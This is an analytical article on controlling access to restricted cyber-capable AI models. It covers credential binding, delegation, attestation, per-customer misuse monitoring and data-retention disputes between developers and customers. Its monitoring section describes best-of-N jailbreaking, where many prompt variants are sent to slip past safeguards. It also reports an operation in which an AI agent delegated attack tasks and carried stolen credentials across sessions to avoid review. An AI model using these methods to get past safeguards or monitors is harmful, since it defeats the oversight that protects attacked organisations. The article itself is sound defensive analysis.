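Paperwork is easier for large companies. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
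- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted report, statement of work or client reference from the past year

This is a fair attempt to let small firms in. A one-person company could qualify if it had been credited under its own name for finding a vulnerability, but a new firm of two excellent but uncertified testers could not. Large organisations also had a head start, since many had spent the two months before June lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, according to Axios.

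A hospital or small software company that can't qualify for direct access can still buy a managed service or a constrained product. For most of them this is probably the better option anyway, because they have nobody to run the model. But it also sends more of the work through a few big vendors. One consultancy might hold unpatched findings for hundreds of clients. This is another case of shared-vendor risk, and a seat limit doesn't reduce it.

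### Platforms between the developer and the user

Some customers reach the model through another company's product. According to a copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026), the coding tool let its enterprise customers apply to Anthropic's programme in June. Approval would let chosen groups of users run some Claude models without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic now offers Defense Access and Red Team Access through such platforms, but not Specialized Access. The customer gets a link from the platform, connects its account and applies to Anthropic directly.

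Anthropic therefore knows which company it has approved. But in an arrangement like Cursor's, the customer chooses the users in the platform's settings, so the platform has to apply those settings correctly. If a software error put every user in the approved group, Anthropic might see only a rise in traffic from a customer it trusts.

Developers can also lack records when customers use a model through a cloud platform. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic doesn't normally have access to customers' prompts or answers when its models are hosted on Amazon's or Google's platform. The exception is for models it designates as "Covered Models", whose traffic it may keep and review. Without such an exception, a developer could forbid resale on a cloud platform but would have to rely on the platform to detect it.

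OpenAI also decides who gets access, so customers who use Daybreak through Amazon still need its approval, though a different services agreement governs their use. A developer's contract with each platform should specify who keeps the user list, who answers questions about a suspicious session, and how quickly they must answer. Otherwise the platform may refer the developer to the customer, whose administrator may have no record beyond what the platform displays.

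## Tying access to verified people, devices and workloads

A contract can forbid a partner from sharing its login, but most logins are what security engineers call bearer credentials. The service checks only that the credential is valid, so a copy works for anyone who has it.

API keys are the simplest example. Anthropic's *Authentication* explains that older keys belong to a workspace rather than a person, so they keep working after the employee who created them leaves. Newer keys belong to a user or a service account (an identity for a program), and they stop working when an administrator removes that owner. But if an engineer gives a contractor a copy of a personal key, the copy works until the engineer loses access or the key expires.

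### Single sign-on

With single sign-on, employees log in to the developer's service through their employer's identity provider, the system that manages their work accounts. The developer's site sends the employee's browser to the identity provider, which checks who the employee is and returns a signed statement. The developer verifies the signature and starts a session.

Anthropic's *Set up single sign-on (SSO)* explains that a company first proves it owns its email domain by publishing a code in the domain's public records. An administrator can then require single sign-on, so that nobody can log in through an emailed link. When someone leaves the company and their work account is closed, they can no longer sign in to the model either.

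The developer still relies on the employer's list of accounts. Many companies give contractors an address on the company's own domain, so a work account doesn't prove that its holder is an employee. If a company turns on automatic sign-up, everyone it has assigned to the Anthropic app gets an account when they first sign in. On Claude's Team plan, Defense Access, the lowest tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, applies to every user. An administrator who assigned a subsidiary's engineers to the app might therefore give them less restricted models without meaning to. On Enterprise plans, administrators can avoid this by granting the programme to particular roles.

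### Passkeys and hardware keys

Single sign-on doesn't help much if an attacker can steal the employee's password. An attacker with a fake login page can collect both the password and a texted code, then use them on the real site within seconds. A passkey prevents this with a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one kept on the employee's device and a matching public one stored by the site. At login, the device uses the private key to sign a random challenge together with the site's address. A fake site has a different address, so the signature it collects doesn't work on the real one.

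Phones and password managers usually copy passkeys between a user's devices, and some let the user share a passkey with other people. OpenAI therefore requires individual members of Daybreak, its cyber access programme, to have a physical security key whose private key can't leave it. During registration, OpenAI also checks the security key's signed statement of its model, and it currently rejects two TrustKey models. FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* argues that such a credential makes a compromised account much harder to resell. This seems right for networks that run thousands of accounts, since each account would need a physical key.

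A user can still hand the security key to a friend, or sign in and let the friend take over. After sign-in, the browser holds a session token, which is usually another bearer credential. Malicious software can copy that token without touching the key. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), the company shortens sessions on accounts with its strictest settings. This gives a thief less time to use a stolen token.

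### Tokens tied to a key on the device

When a browser opens a secure page, the website proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the user's machine does the same, signing part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the private key that matches its certificate. A stranger who finds the partner's API key in public code can't use it without that private key, which never crosses the network.

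OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes how a customer uploads the certificate of an authority it trusts and activates it for a project. Every request to that project then needs an accepted client certificate as well as the usual key or token. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes similar protection for enterprise customers.

The partner decides who gets these certificates, so it can issue one to a contractor's server. OpenAI doesn't check the public lists of revoked certificates, so if someone steals a private key, the partner itself has to block the certificate, for example by deactivating the authority that issued it.

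OpenAI also checks the certificate and the token separately, so a token stolen from one of a partner's servers could work on another server that has its own accepted certificate. A stricter design includes a fingerprint of the certificate in the token, so that the token works only with that certificate.

DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) does something similar without certificates. The program creates a key pair, and the service that issues the token includes a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the program signs a note containing the request's address and method, the time and a unique number. The server rejects the request if the signing key doesn't match the fingerprint, and it can also reject a request that reuses a number. OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange* states that its tokens don't use DPoP and aren't bound to a certificate.

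Binding a token to a key stops a thief from using a copy elsewhere, but a contractor can still send prompts through a relay program on the partner's server, because the server signs those requests like any others.

### Short-lived tokens for programs

A program that runs overnight can't tap a security key. Workload identity federation lets it use an identity that it already has on the partner's systems:

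1. The partner's cloud platform gives the program a signed identity token stating which program it is.
2. The program sends this token to the AI developer.
3. The developer checks the signature and compares the token with a rule that the partner has set, such as "our code scanner may act as this service account".
4. The developer returns a short-lived access token, and the program repeats the process before it expires.

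Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced the feature's general availability in June. Anthropic records every exchange and request against the service account, so the partner can see which program sent each request. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar system.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* gives the exact lifetime of an access token. If the rule allows a lifetime of *L* and the identity token has *R* left, the access token lasts for:

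min(*L*, 2*R*), but at least 60 seconds

*L* defaults to an hour and can be at most 24 hours. An identity token with five minutes left produces an access token that lasts at most ten minutes. OpenAI's access tokens last at most an hour and never outlive the identity token. By default, Anthropic also refuses to exchange the same identity token twice if the token carries a unique number.

Short credential lifetimes solve much of the problem of forgotten keys. A credential stolen at a random point in its life works for another three and a half days on average if its lifetime is seven days, and for 30 minutes if its lifetime is an hour. But an attacker with an automated tool can do a lot in 30 minutes, and expiry doesn't stop a partner that keeps sending a contractor new tokens.

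Federation can also leave a static secret at an earlier step. In *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API*, a tutorial from the identity software company WSO2, an AI agent signs in to an identity server with an ID and a secret, then exchanges the resulting token for access to Claude. The agent no longer needs an API key, but someone who copied its secret could keep getting new tokens until an administrator replaced the secret.

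The partner's rules also determine which programs get access. GitHub's automation service signs identity tokens for programs at many companies, so a rule that checked only for GitHub's signature would admit programs from any of them. Anthropic requires at least one further condition, but a partner could still write a rule that admits a contractor's program. For restricted models, the developer could review each new identity provider and rule before it takes effect. A security team would probably need only a few providers and rules.

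### When an approved user acts for someone else

These methods can confirm that an approved person, device or program is present, but not who benefits from the work. Christina Chapman, the Arizona woman who helped North Koreans get remote jobs, kept employers' laptops running in her home while the workers controlled them from abroad. A check on the device or its internet address would have found a real company laptop in the United States.

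In the Mythos Preview leak of April 2026, a hardware key might have stopped the Discord group from using the contractor's credentials on its own, but the contractor could still have typed in the group's prompts.

Hardware keys make this kind of favour less convenient, because someone who could once have sent a password in a message now has to lend a physical object or stay involved. The hospital studies suggest that people often share logins to save time, so making sharing slower than getting proper access could prevent much of the casual kind. It would do little to stop someone who is paid to help an outsider.

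### Remote attestation

A developer may also want evidence about the machine that sends a request. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, defines three roles for this process. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier evaluates the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester.

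Suppose a partner's laptop requests access to a restricted model. As the laptop starts, its security chip records a fingerprint of each important piece of software. A verifier sends the laptop a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprints, so the laptop can't reuse an old answer. The verifier compares the fingerprints with approved values and gives the result to the developer, known as the relying party. The developer then doesn't have to evaluate the fingerprints itself. One draft in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* describes it as unrealistic to expect every relying party to judge such complicated evidence.

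Anthropic already supports a limited version of this for apps on Apple devices. According to Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps*, an app requests a challenge from Anthropic and uses Apple's service to prove that it is a genuine, unmodified copy. Anthropic then issues a token that lasts an hour. The feature is still in beta and doesn't work through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms. Anthropic also warns that the feature identifies the app, "not the person using it".

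Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) describes an approximate count of the attested keys created on one device over 30 days, which offers a partial check for relays. An unusually high count can indicate that a compromised device is acting as a broker for others. Apple has also extended App Attest to macOS 27, which makes it more useful for security engineers, who mostly work on computers rather than phones.

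### Attesting use of a restricted model

A full attestation of use would cover the device, the program and the network. The developer might issue a token only if the request came from a managed laptop on the partner's network, running an approved version of the partner's software. The developer could also ask the user to tap a security key at the start of each session.

This would work best for a program with a narrow job. Suppose a partner sells a code scanner that returns patches but never shows customers the model's raw output. The developer could check one version of the scanner and accept requests only from that version, which would give it technical evidence that the product followed its contract. It would also have to approve each new version, perhaps every week. A general-purpose agent is much harder to control this way, because a genuine copy will answer an outsider's question as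 readily as an employee's.

Developers also call a partner's signed statement attestation, but it is a different kind of evidence from cryptographic attestation. A company can state that it has checked its employees' backgrounds, which no chip can verify. The developer can enforce this promise but has no proof that the checks took place. Cryptographic attestation covers fewer facts, but the developer can check them again whenever it issues a token.

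Confidential computing can provide some of this cryptographic evidence. Intel and AMD processors can run a program in encrypted memory that even the cloud company's administrators can't normally read, and some Nvidia AI chips offer similar protection. The hardware can also sign a measurement of the program it has loaded. If a partner ran its approved agent this way, it would be much harder for an employee to copy the agent's token or alter the agent to forward outsiders' prompts.

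The technology has known weaknesses. Researchers have repeatedly recovered protected data by observing side effects such as timing and memory use. In 2025, several teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could attack it by attaching inexpensive equipment to its memory, in some cases extracting the keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key could forge evidence that an unprotected machine is protected. A partner that owns the server has this physical access, so a developer should generally prefer a server at a cloud company, where the partner's staff can't open the case. The measurement also shows only which program is running, so an attested program may still contain bugs.

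### Permission to delegate

A partner sometimes has good reason to let a contractor do part of a job. SPKI, a system for authorising cryptographic keys that the IETF developed in the 1990s, lets the owner of a service decide whether people given permission to use it may pass that permission on. According to an early IETF draft, an SPKI certificate grants a specific authority to a key instead of tying the key to a person's name.

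As Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, sets out, the system reduces each certificate to five items: the issuer, the subject, whether the subject may delegate, what it may do, and for how long. Two certificates combine as follows, where *A* is the authority and *V* is the period of validity:

(developer, partner, yes, *A*₁, *V*₁) + (partner, contractor, no, *A*₂, *V*₂) → (developer, contractor, no, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂)

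The symbol ∩ means overlap. If the developer lets the partner use projects 1 and 2 until June, and the partner grants the contractor projects 2 and 3 until March, the contractor gets only project 2, until March. If the developer's certificate doesn't allow delegation, the two certificates don't combine and the contractor gets nothing. This rule prevents the automatic transitive trust that Christianson and Harbison criticised.

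SPKI's designers also considered limiting the number of steps in a delegation chain but, according to the IETF, chose a simple yes or no on whether a holder may delegate access. A step limit would be weak protection here because a partner limited to one step could still authorise a hundred contractors directly. A partner barred from delegating could still lend out its private key, though keeping the key in hardware makes this harder.

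Macaroons, which a team led by Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the issuer. The developer starts with a secret key *k* and computes a keyed fingerprint of the token's identifier:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

The partner can add a restriction, such as "project 2 only", and compute:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, restriction)

It gives the contractor the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. The contractor can add more restrictions but can't remove the first one, because it can't compute *s*₀ from *s*₁. The developer knows *k*, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result.

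Macaroons would be useful for giving a contractor access for one afternoon, but the developer might not know about the contractor until it received the token, and not even then if the restrictions didn't name anyone. An ordinary macaroon is also a bearer credential, so the contractor could pass it on. To use macaroons for restricted access, a developer would need to require restrictions that name the contractor and tie the token to the contractor's key.

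### One request, from an employee to a subcontractor's tool

Suppose Maya, an engineer at an approved testing firm, asks an AI agent to examine a client's mobile app. The agent uses the restricted model and a code-analysis tool on a subcontractor's server.

1. Maya signs in to her employer's identity provider with a hardware key and starts the agent.
2. The agent exchanges its own identity token for an access token, which names the agent's service account.
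3. The agent sends a prompt. The developer can see the service account but not Maya.
4. The agent sends part of the model's answer to the subcontractor's tool, then includes the tool's reply in its next prompt. The developer sees only another request from the agent.
5. The tool needs to ask the model a question itself. If the agent gives it the access token, its requests carry the agent's identity.

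RFC 8693, a token exchange standard from 2020, offers a way to record each party. A token can name both the person on whose behalf a program is working and the program that is acting. When the subcontractor's tool needs access, it exchanges the token it has received for a new one:

| Who sends the request | On whose behalf | Current actor | Earlier actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Maya | Agent | None |
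| Subcontractor's tool | Maya | Tool | Agent |

The developer could accept the agent's request but refuse the tool's, because the tool isn't approved. Under the standard, a service considers the current actor when deciding on access and treats earlier actors only as information. To reject every chain involving an unapproved company, a developer would need to add its own rule.

Today's federation systems don't go this far. OpenAI's system uses RFC 8693's request format, as does the equivalent described in *Workload Identity Federation* from OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many models. But OpenAI's exchange takes one token, for the workload, and returns one for a service account. Anthropic's exchange follows a different standard and also returns a token for a service account. OpenAI's separate system for Codex, its coding tool, can map a program to a named user. In Maya's case,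 that would identify Maya but not the agent.

For now, the testing firm could give each engineer's agent its own service account, so that the developer could ask the firm about one engineer's sessions instead of the whole team's. OpenAI allows up to 50 service account mappings for each identity provider, which is enough for a team of 25.

Even a complete record of the chain of actors would miss step 4, in which the agent sends the model's output to the subcontractor without asking the developer for anything. The agent could also present the tool's question as its own. Recording the chain helps honest companies enforce their limits, but a company that wants to hide a subcontractor can leave it out.

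### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic's conditions become stricter with each tier. The table combines what partners must attest with the settings that Anthropic requires in its developer console.

| Condition | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | More than a password; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
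| API keys in the console | Expire within seven days; not allowed from 15 December | Turned off | Turned off |
| Accounts and devices | None listed | Company-domain accounts and devices the organisation controls | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| Network | None listed | Controls on outbound connections | The same |
| Staff | None listed | Background checks | The same |

The list of controls for the upper two tiers still includes replacing API keys every seven days, although the console requires those tiers to turn keys off. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer allow static or long-lived keys either, and Anthropic recommends that partners switch to workload identity federation now.

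Anthropic's software enforces some of these conditions. A workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* adds that requests can fail if a user's single sign-on session has ended or a program's token has expired.

OpenAI is particularly strict with individuals. In June 2026 it began requiring individual users of its most permissive cyber models to use its strongest account settings. A passkey stored on a phone could qualify at first, but existing individual members then had until 1 October to register a physical key. Organisations had an easier option, since OpenAI said in April that they could instead attest that their single sign-on was phishing-resistant.

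OpenAI tells organisations to enforce single sign-on wherever they use Daybreak Red, the higher tier. For GPT-6 Cyber, it adds the list of approved internet addresses but still lets programs use API keys. Its onboarding guide doesn't list background checks or managed devices, though OpenAI may set further conditions privately.

Anthropic's ban on static keys probably prevents more accidental leaks than OpenAI's address list, because it removes the secret that programmers tend to publish or share. The address list still helps against a thief with an unexpired token. A developer could reasonably require both, along with OpenAI's hardware keys for everyone who signs in.

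### Cost and privacy

Security keys are fairly cheap. At about $50 each, giving two to each member of a 25-person team would cost $2,500. If 200,000 organisations each needed that many, the total would be $500 million, though many security teams already own suitable keys. Running an identity provider and managing laptops would probably cost small firms more than the keys.

Replacing API keys also requires care. If Anthropic's software library finds both an API key and a federated identity, it uses the key, so a partner can set up federation and unknowingly keep using the old key. A Defense Access program that still depends on a forgotten key could stop working after 15 December.

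Strict sign-in rules can lock out legitimate users. OpenAI imposes a 48-hour wait when someone uses a recovery key, and a person who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. If a company requires single sign-on for Claude and its identity provider's certificate expires, nobody there can sign in to update the certificate without Anthropic's help. A lockout would be serious during a cyberattack, so partners need backup keys and a tested recovery plan.

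Attestation can also reveal more than a developer needs to know. A hardware key's signed statement includes the key's model, and evidence from a laptop might list its security software. If each request identified the employee behind it, the developer could build a detailed record of that person's work and perhaps infer which clients they served.

A partner could reduce this exposure by giving each employee a random but permanent identifier and keeping the list of names itself. The developer could still notice if one identifier appeared on ten devices, and could ask for the name when it had a reason. Some forms of attestation let a device prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which device it is. In 2026, the IETF was still working on a draft for this kind of anonymous attestation. Complete anonymity would be a poor fit for restricted access, because the developer couldn't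 tell 25 approved engineers from one engineer's laptop serving 25 people.

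## Monitoring use customer by customer

Per-tenant monitoring means analysing one customer's traffic over time for misuse, shared credentials or unapproved users. If an approved engineer signs in with a hardware key and then types in a contractor's prompts, every sign-in check succeeds, but the developer may notice a change in the account's traffic. This monitoring requires records of what customers did, and for much of 2026 Anthropic and its customers disagreed about who should hold them.

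### What a developer can log

Each request to a hosted model can leave a record of its content, meaning the prompt and the model's answer. It can also leave metadata, which is everything around that content, such as the account, credential, time, internet address and amount of text. A developer that charges by the amount of text has to keep some metadata just to send a bill.

Metadata can show that one login is active in two countries at once, but the developer generally needs the content to see that someone is using a bank's login to test a hospital's systems.

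Zero data retention mainly removes the content. Anthropic still keeps its safety classifiers' results for customers with this arrangement so that it can enforce its usage policy.

Partners can keep records too. Anthropic offers customers an activity feed, which it keeps for six years and which they can send to their existing security software. The feed for its developer platform leaves out conversations. Anthropic also advises businesses that build on its API to have their own staff review flagged prompts, and suggests that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models, save prompts and answers in their own storage.

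### Building a baseline

A baseline describes what is normal for one customer. Suppose a testing firm has 25 approved engineers. For the first four weeks, the developer's software records the usual networks, working hours, daily number of requests and kinds of task for each engineer and each automated program. After that, it scores each new day by how far that day's use departs from the record.

For volume, the simplest score is:

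(today's requests − average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the number usually varies. If a code scanner averages 1,000 requests a day with a standard deviation of 100, a day with 1,600 scores 6. That would be extraordinary if traffic followed a bell curve, but security work comes in bursts, and the firm may have started a large job. A more robust rule flags a day only if it is busier than 99% of the account's earlier days. Even if usage patterns don't change, this rule flags about one day of legitimate use in 100, so a team of 25 would produce an alert roughly every four working days.

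A new partner has no usage history, so the developer has to compare it with similar partners, such as other testing firms of the same size. An outsider who has access from the start is a more serious problem, because their use becomes part of the baseline. The Discord group began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. If Anthropic had spent the next four weeks recording normal use for that login, it would have included the group's activity.

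### Signals of a shared or stolen login

| Signal | What might suggest sharing or theft | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Location | One login is active in Seoul and London within an hour | The engineer's traffic passes through a company network abroad |
| Timing | A person's login is busy around the clock | An agent is working overnight |
| Volume | Daily requests triple | A big project has started |
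| Change of task | A login that reviewed the partner's own code starts testing another company's systems | The partner has just bought that company |

Agents make the timing and volume signals much less useful than they were for human users. An engineer can run 20 agents at once and leave them working all weekend, which looks a lot like 20 people sharing a login.

Some access controls also hide the location signal. Under OpenAI's address list for GPT-6 Cyber, a contractor connected to the partner's network appears to be in the partner's office. The developer then has to rely more on the other signals. Only one of these, a change of task, requires the developer to read the content.

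### Why single requests reveal so little

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of 500 succeeded. Real variations aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower. A filter that checks each request separately gives the sender a new chance every time, but 500 nearly identical prompts in one afternoon are easy to recognise as a group.

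Other misuse involves no suspicious prompt. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays OpenAI's example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that stolen keys pose the same problem. A thief looking for flaws in a web server may send much the same prompt as the engineer who owns the key.

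The evidence may also be spread over several sessions. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations, drawn from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so anyone reviewing a single session would have seen only part of the operation.

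Unauthorized use is sometimes spread over several customers. Suppose a testing firm holds logins at 20 partners and an outsider uses them all. Each partner sees one slightly odd account, and only someone who can compare the 20 accounts will notice that they share a device. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns partly by comparing accounts in this way.

### How well detection has worked in tests

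Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its new monitoring system. The closest published experiments are more than 20 years old and concern people typing commands on a shared computer system.

Schonlau and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, tested how well six statistical methods could detect whether a block of 100 commands had been typed by the account holder or an intruder. They collected 15,000 commands from each of 70 users, treated 50 of the users as account holders and the other 20 as intruders, and inserted some of the intruders' commands into the later part of the holders' records. The most sensitive method caught 69% of the intruders' blocks but also flagged 6.7% of the genuine ones. The method with the fewest false alarms flagged 1.4% of the genuine blocks and caught 39% of the intruders'.

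Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, did better on the same data with a simpler method. They counted how often each user typed each command, then compared the chance that the account holder would produce a given block with the chance that somebody else would. When they updated the counts along the way, the method caught 61.5% of the intruders' blocks with a false alarm rate of 1.3%.

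The "intruders" in these tests were ordinary users doing their usual work, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for a contractor on a borrowed login. A developer should be able to improve on the results, because the test data contained no locations or times. But agents now write many of the requests, and two engineers using the same agent may look more alike than two people typing their own commands. Someone needs to repeat the experiment with AI traffic, which a developer could do cheaply by asking a few partners to swap logins under supervision and counting how many swaps its software detected.

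### Why most alerts are false

When sharing is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a programme has 15,000 accounts and outsiders share 0.1% of them, or 15. The detector catches 90% of the shared accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

- true alerts: 15 × 0.9 = 13.5
- false alerts: 14,985 × 0.01 ≈ 150

Only about 8% of the alerts are right. In general, if *p* is the proportion of accounts that are shared, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the proportion of correct alerts is:

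*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Catching every shared account would raise the figure only to 9%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%. A developer therefore gains far more by reducing false alarms than by making the detector more sensitive.

The base rate explains why a detector can do well in an experiment and badly in use. About 5% of the test blocks in the 2001 data came from intruders, and roughly 70% of the alerts from Maxion and Townsend's method were right. If only 0.1% of the blocks had come from intruders, less than 5% of the alerts would have been right.

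A second signal can help enormously. The table adds one with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate.

| Rule for raising an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Proportion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 13.5 | 150 | 8% |
| Either signal | 14.9 | 298 | 5% |
| Both signals, if independent | 12.2 | 1.5 | 89% |
| Both signals, if the second also appears in 30% of the first's false alarms | 12.2 | 45 | 21% |

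Before any alert, the odds that a given account is shared are 1 to 999. Each signal is 90 times as likely to appear on a shared account as on an honest one (0.9 / 0.01), so it multiplies the odds by 90. One signal raises the odds to 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. Two independent signals raise them to 8,100 to 999, or about 8 to 1. Requiring both signals misses a few more shared accounts, because an account must now set off both.

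Real signals are seldom independent, which is why the last row of the table matters. An engineer who flies to a client's office abroad has a new location, different hours and a new task, all on the same day. Location and volume are probably a better pair than location and timing, because travel changes both where and when someone works but doesn't necessarily change how much work they do.

More frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If the software tests every account once a week and raises 150 false alarms each time, it raises about 7,800 a year. Suspending every flagged account would lock out about 11 honest users for each shared login it closed, some of them perhaps while under attack.

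An alert that is right 8% of the time can still be useful if the first response takes little effort. The developer could ask the user to tap their security key again, which takes an honest engineer a few seconds and stops a thief who has only copied a session token. It won't stop an engineer who is helping a friend. To detect this, the developer has to ask the partner who was using the account and why. The developer can save those questions for accounts with two signals.

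### The 30-day rule and the objections to it

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 so that it could look for patterns over time. The rule covered every platform that offered the models and overrode customers' existing zero-retention arrangements. Staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated systems flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, and it may keep flagged ones for up to two years.

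Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" but had not explained why that should be 30 days. A longer period reveals patterns that develop more slowly, but it also leaves more data for someone to steal.

Many customers accepted the security argument but couldn't use the models. A company that lets Anthropic store its data may have to notify its own customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business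 if its rivals didn't impose the same one.

Amazon's customers complained that to use the new models on Bedrock in June, they had to turn on a setting that let AWS, Amazon's cloud business, share their data with the model's developer. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that some teams had chosen Bedrock specifically to keep their data inside it, and that Anthropic had signalled that the requirement would continue.

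### Monitoring data that the customer holds

On 19 August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how the system looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. It was testing the system with early customers and planned to start a wider rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

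Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. More than 100 customers, including large banks, helped with the design, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and of stolen or leaked credentials. The customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, and have its own staff review whatever the software flags.

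Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in late November. It works through Anthropic's platform, Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's Foundry platform to follow. Eligible organisations can use it with Mythos 5.2 as well as the public models.

| Arrangement | Where the content sits | Who holds the keys | Who sees an alert |
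|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if they run the service | Anthropic or the cloud provider; eligible customers can add their own | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers may read flagged content |
| EFS with all its options on | The customer's cloud storage | The customer | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees the category and severity |

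An EFS alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team collects it from the company's own storage or through an API, then looks up the conversations itself.

These designs keep the developer's employees away from the content, but the developer's software still has to decrypt and read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected that moving a compulsory copy to the customer's cloud isn't the same as having no copy. This is correct, but the scheme keeps a copy on purpose, because a monitor needs last week's requests to compare them with today's.

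Pogorelec reports that under EFS neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data reaches the customer's storage. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's general documentation, *API and data retention*, in which Anthropic reserves the right to keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with zero data retention. A partner whose prompts contain privileged legal files should ask which policy applies.

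Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible members of its Cyber Verification Program keep their existing zero data retention for Mythos 5.2. Under that arrangement, requests are screened one at a time, so some users of Anthropic's least restricted model were temporarily among the customers whose traffic it was least able to monitor.

### When the partner is the source of the leak

Sending alerts to the customer works well when a key has been stolen. The customer's security team knows who is on holiday, which office opened last week and whether anyone runs jobs from Brazil at 3 a.m., so it can sort the 150 false alarms from the 14 true ones faster than the developer can. An honest customer also has good reason to cancel a thief's access.

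Onward leakage often begins with the partner itself. Suppose a consultancy lends a login to its subsidiary in another country. The software detects the new location and kind of work and alerts the consultancy. An analyst there recognises the subsidiary's network, decides that no intruder is involved and closes the case. That is the right decision from the consultancy's point of view, but the developer never approved the subsidiary and, with EFS fully switched on, may never learn that it has access.

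A partner that knows it has broken the rules has even less reason to tell the developer, because it could lose its access and, under OpenAI's addendum, face unlimited liability. The contract may require it to report unauthorised use, but the developer can't easily enforce that duty if only the partner has seen the evidence. Export control would have the same weakness if inspectors reported only to the company they had inspected.

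Private Safety Processing is better on this point because OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert and can decide whether to act. But its preview focuses on misuse such as cyberattacks and doesn't list account sharing. A subsidiary that uses a borrowed login for legitimate security work may not trigger a misuse alert.

An intruder who takes over a partner's cloud account might be able to delete the stored conversations, the alerts or both. The developer can limit this risk by refusing requests to the restricted model whenever its monitoring software can't read the log.

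### The privacy case and some compromises

There is a strong argument for letting customers review their own alerts. Banks, law firms and drug companies must follow rules about who may see non-public information, privileged documents or safety reports, and their reviewers already have the necessary training and clearance. If a developer's reviewer opened a conversation to check for a shared login, they might read the legal strategy of a law firm's client.

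Conversations with restricted cyber models describe unpatched flaws, which is another reason not to store all the logs with the developer. A developer that kept 30 days of conversations from hundreds of partners would hold one of the world's most valuable collections of such flaws, and a thief who broke in could take them without using a partner's login. Storing the logs in the partners' own clouds avoids creating that single target, although some partners will protect their logs less well than the developer would have.

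Courts can also demand stored data. In The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

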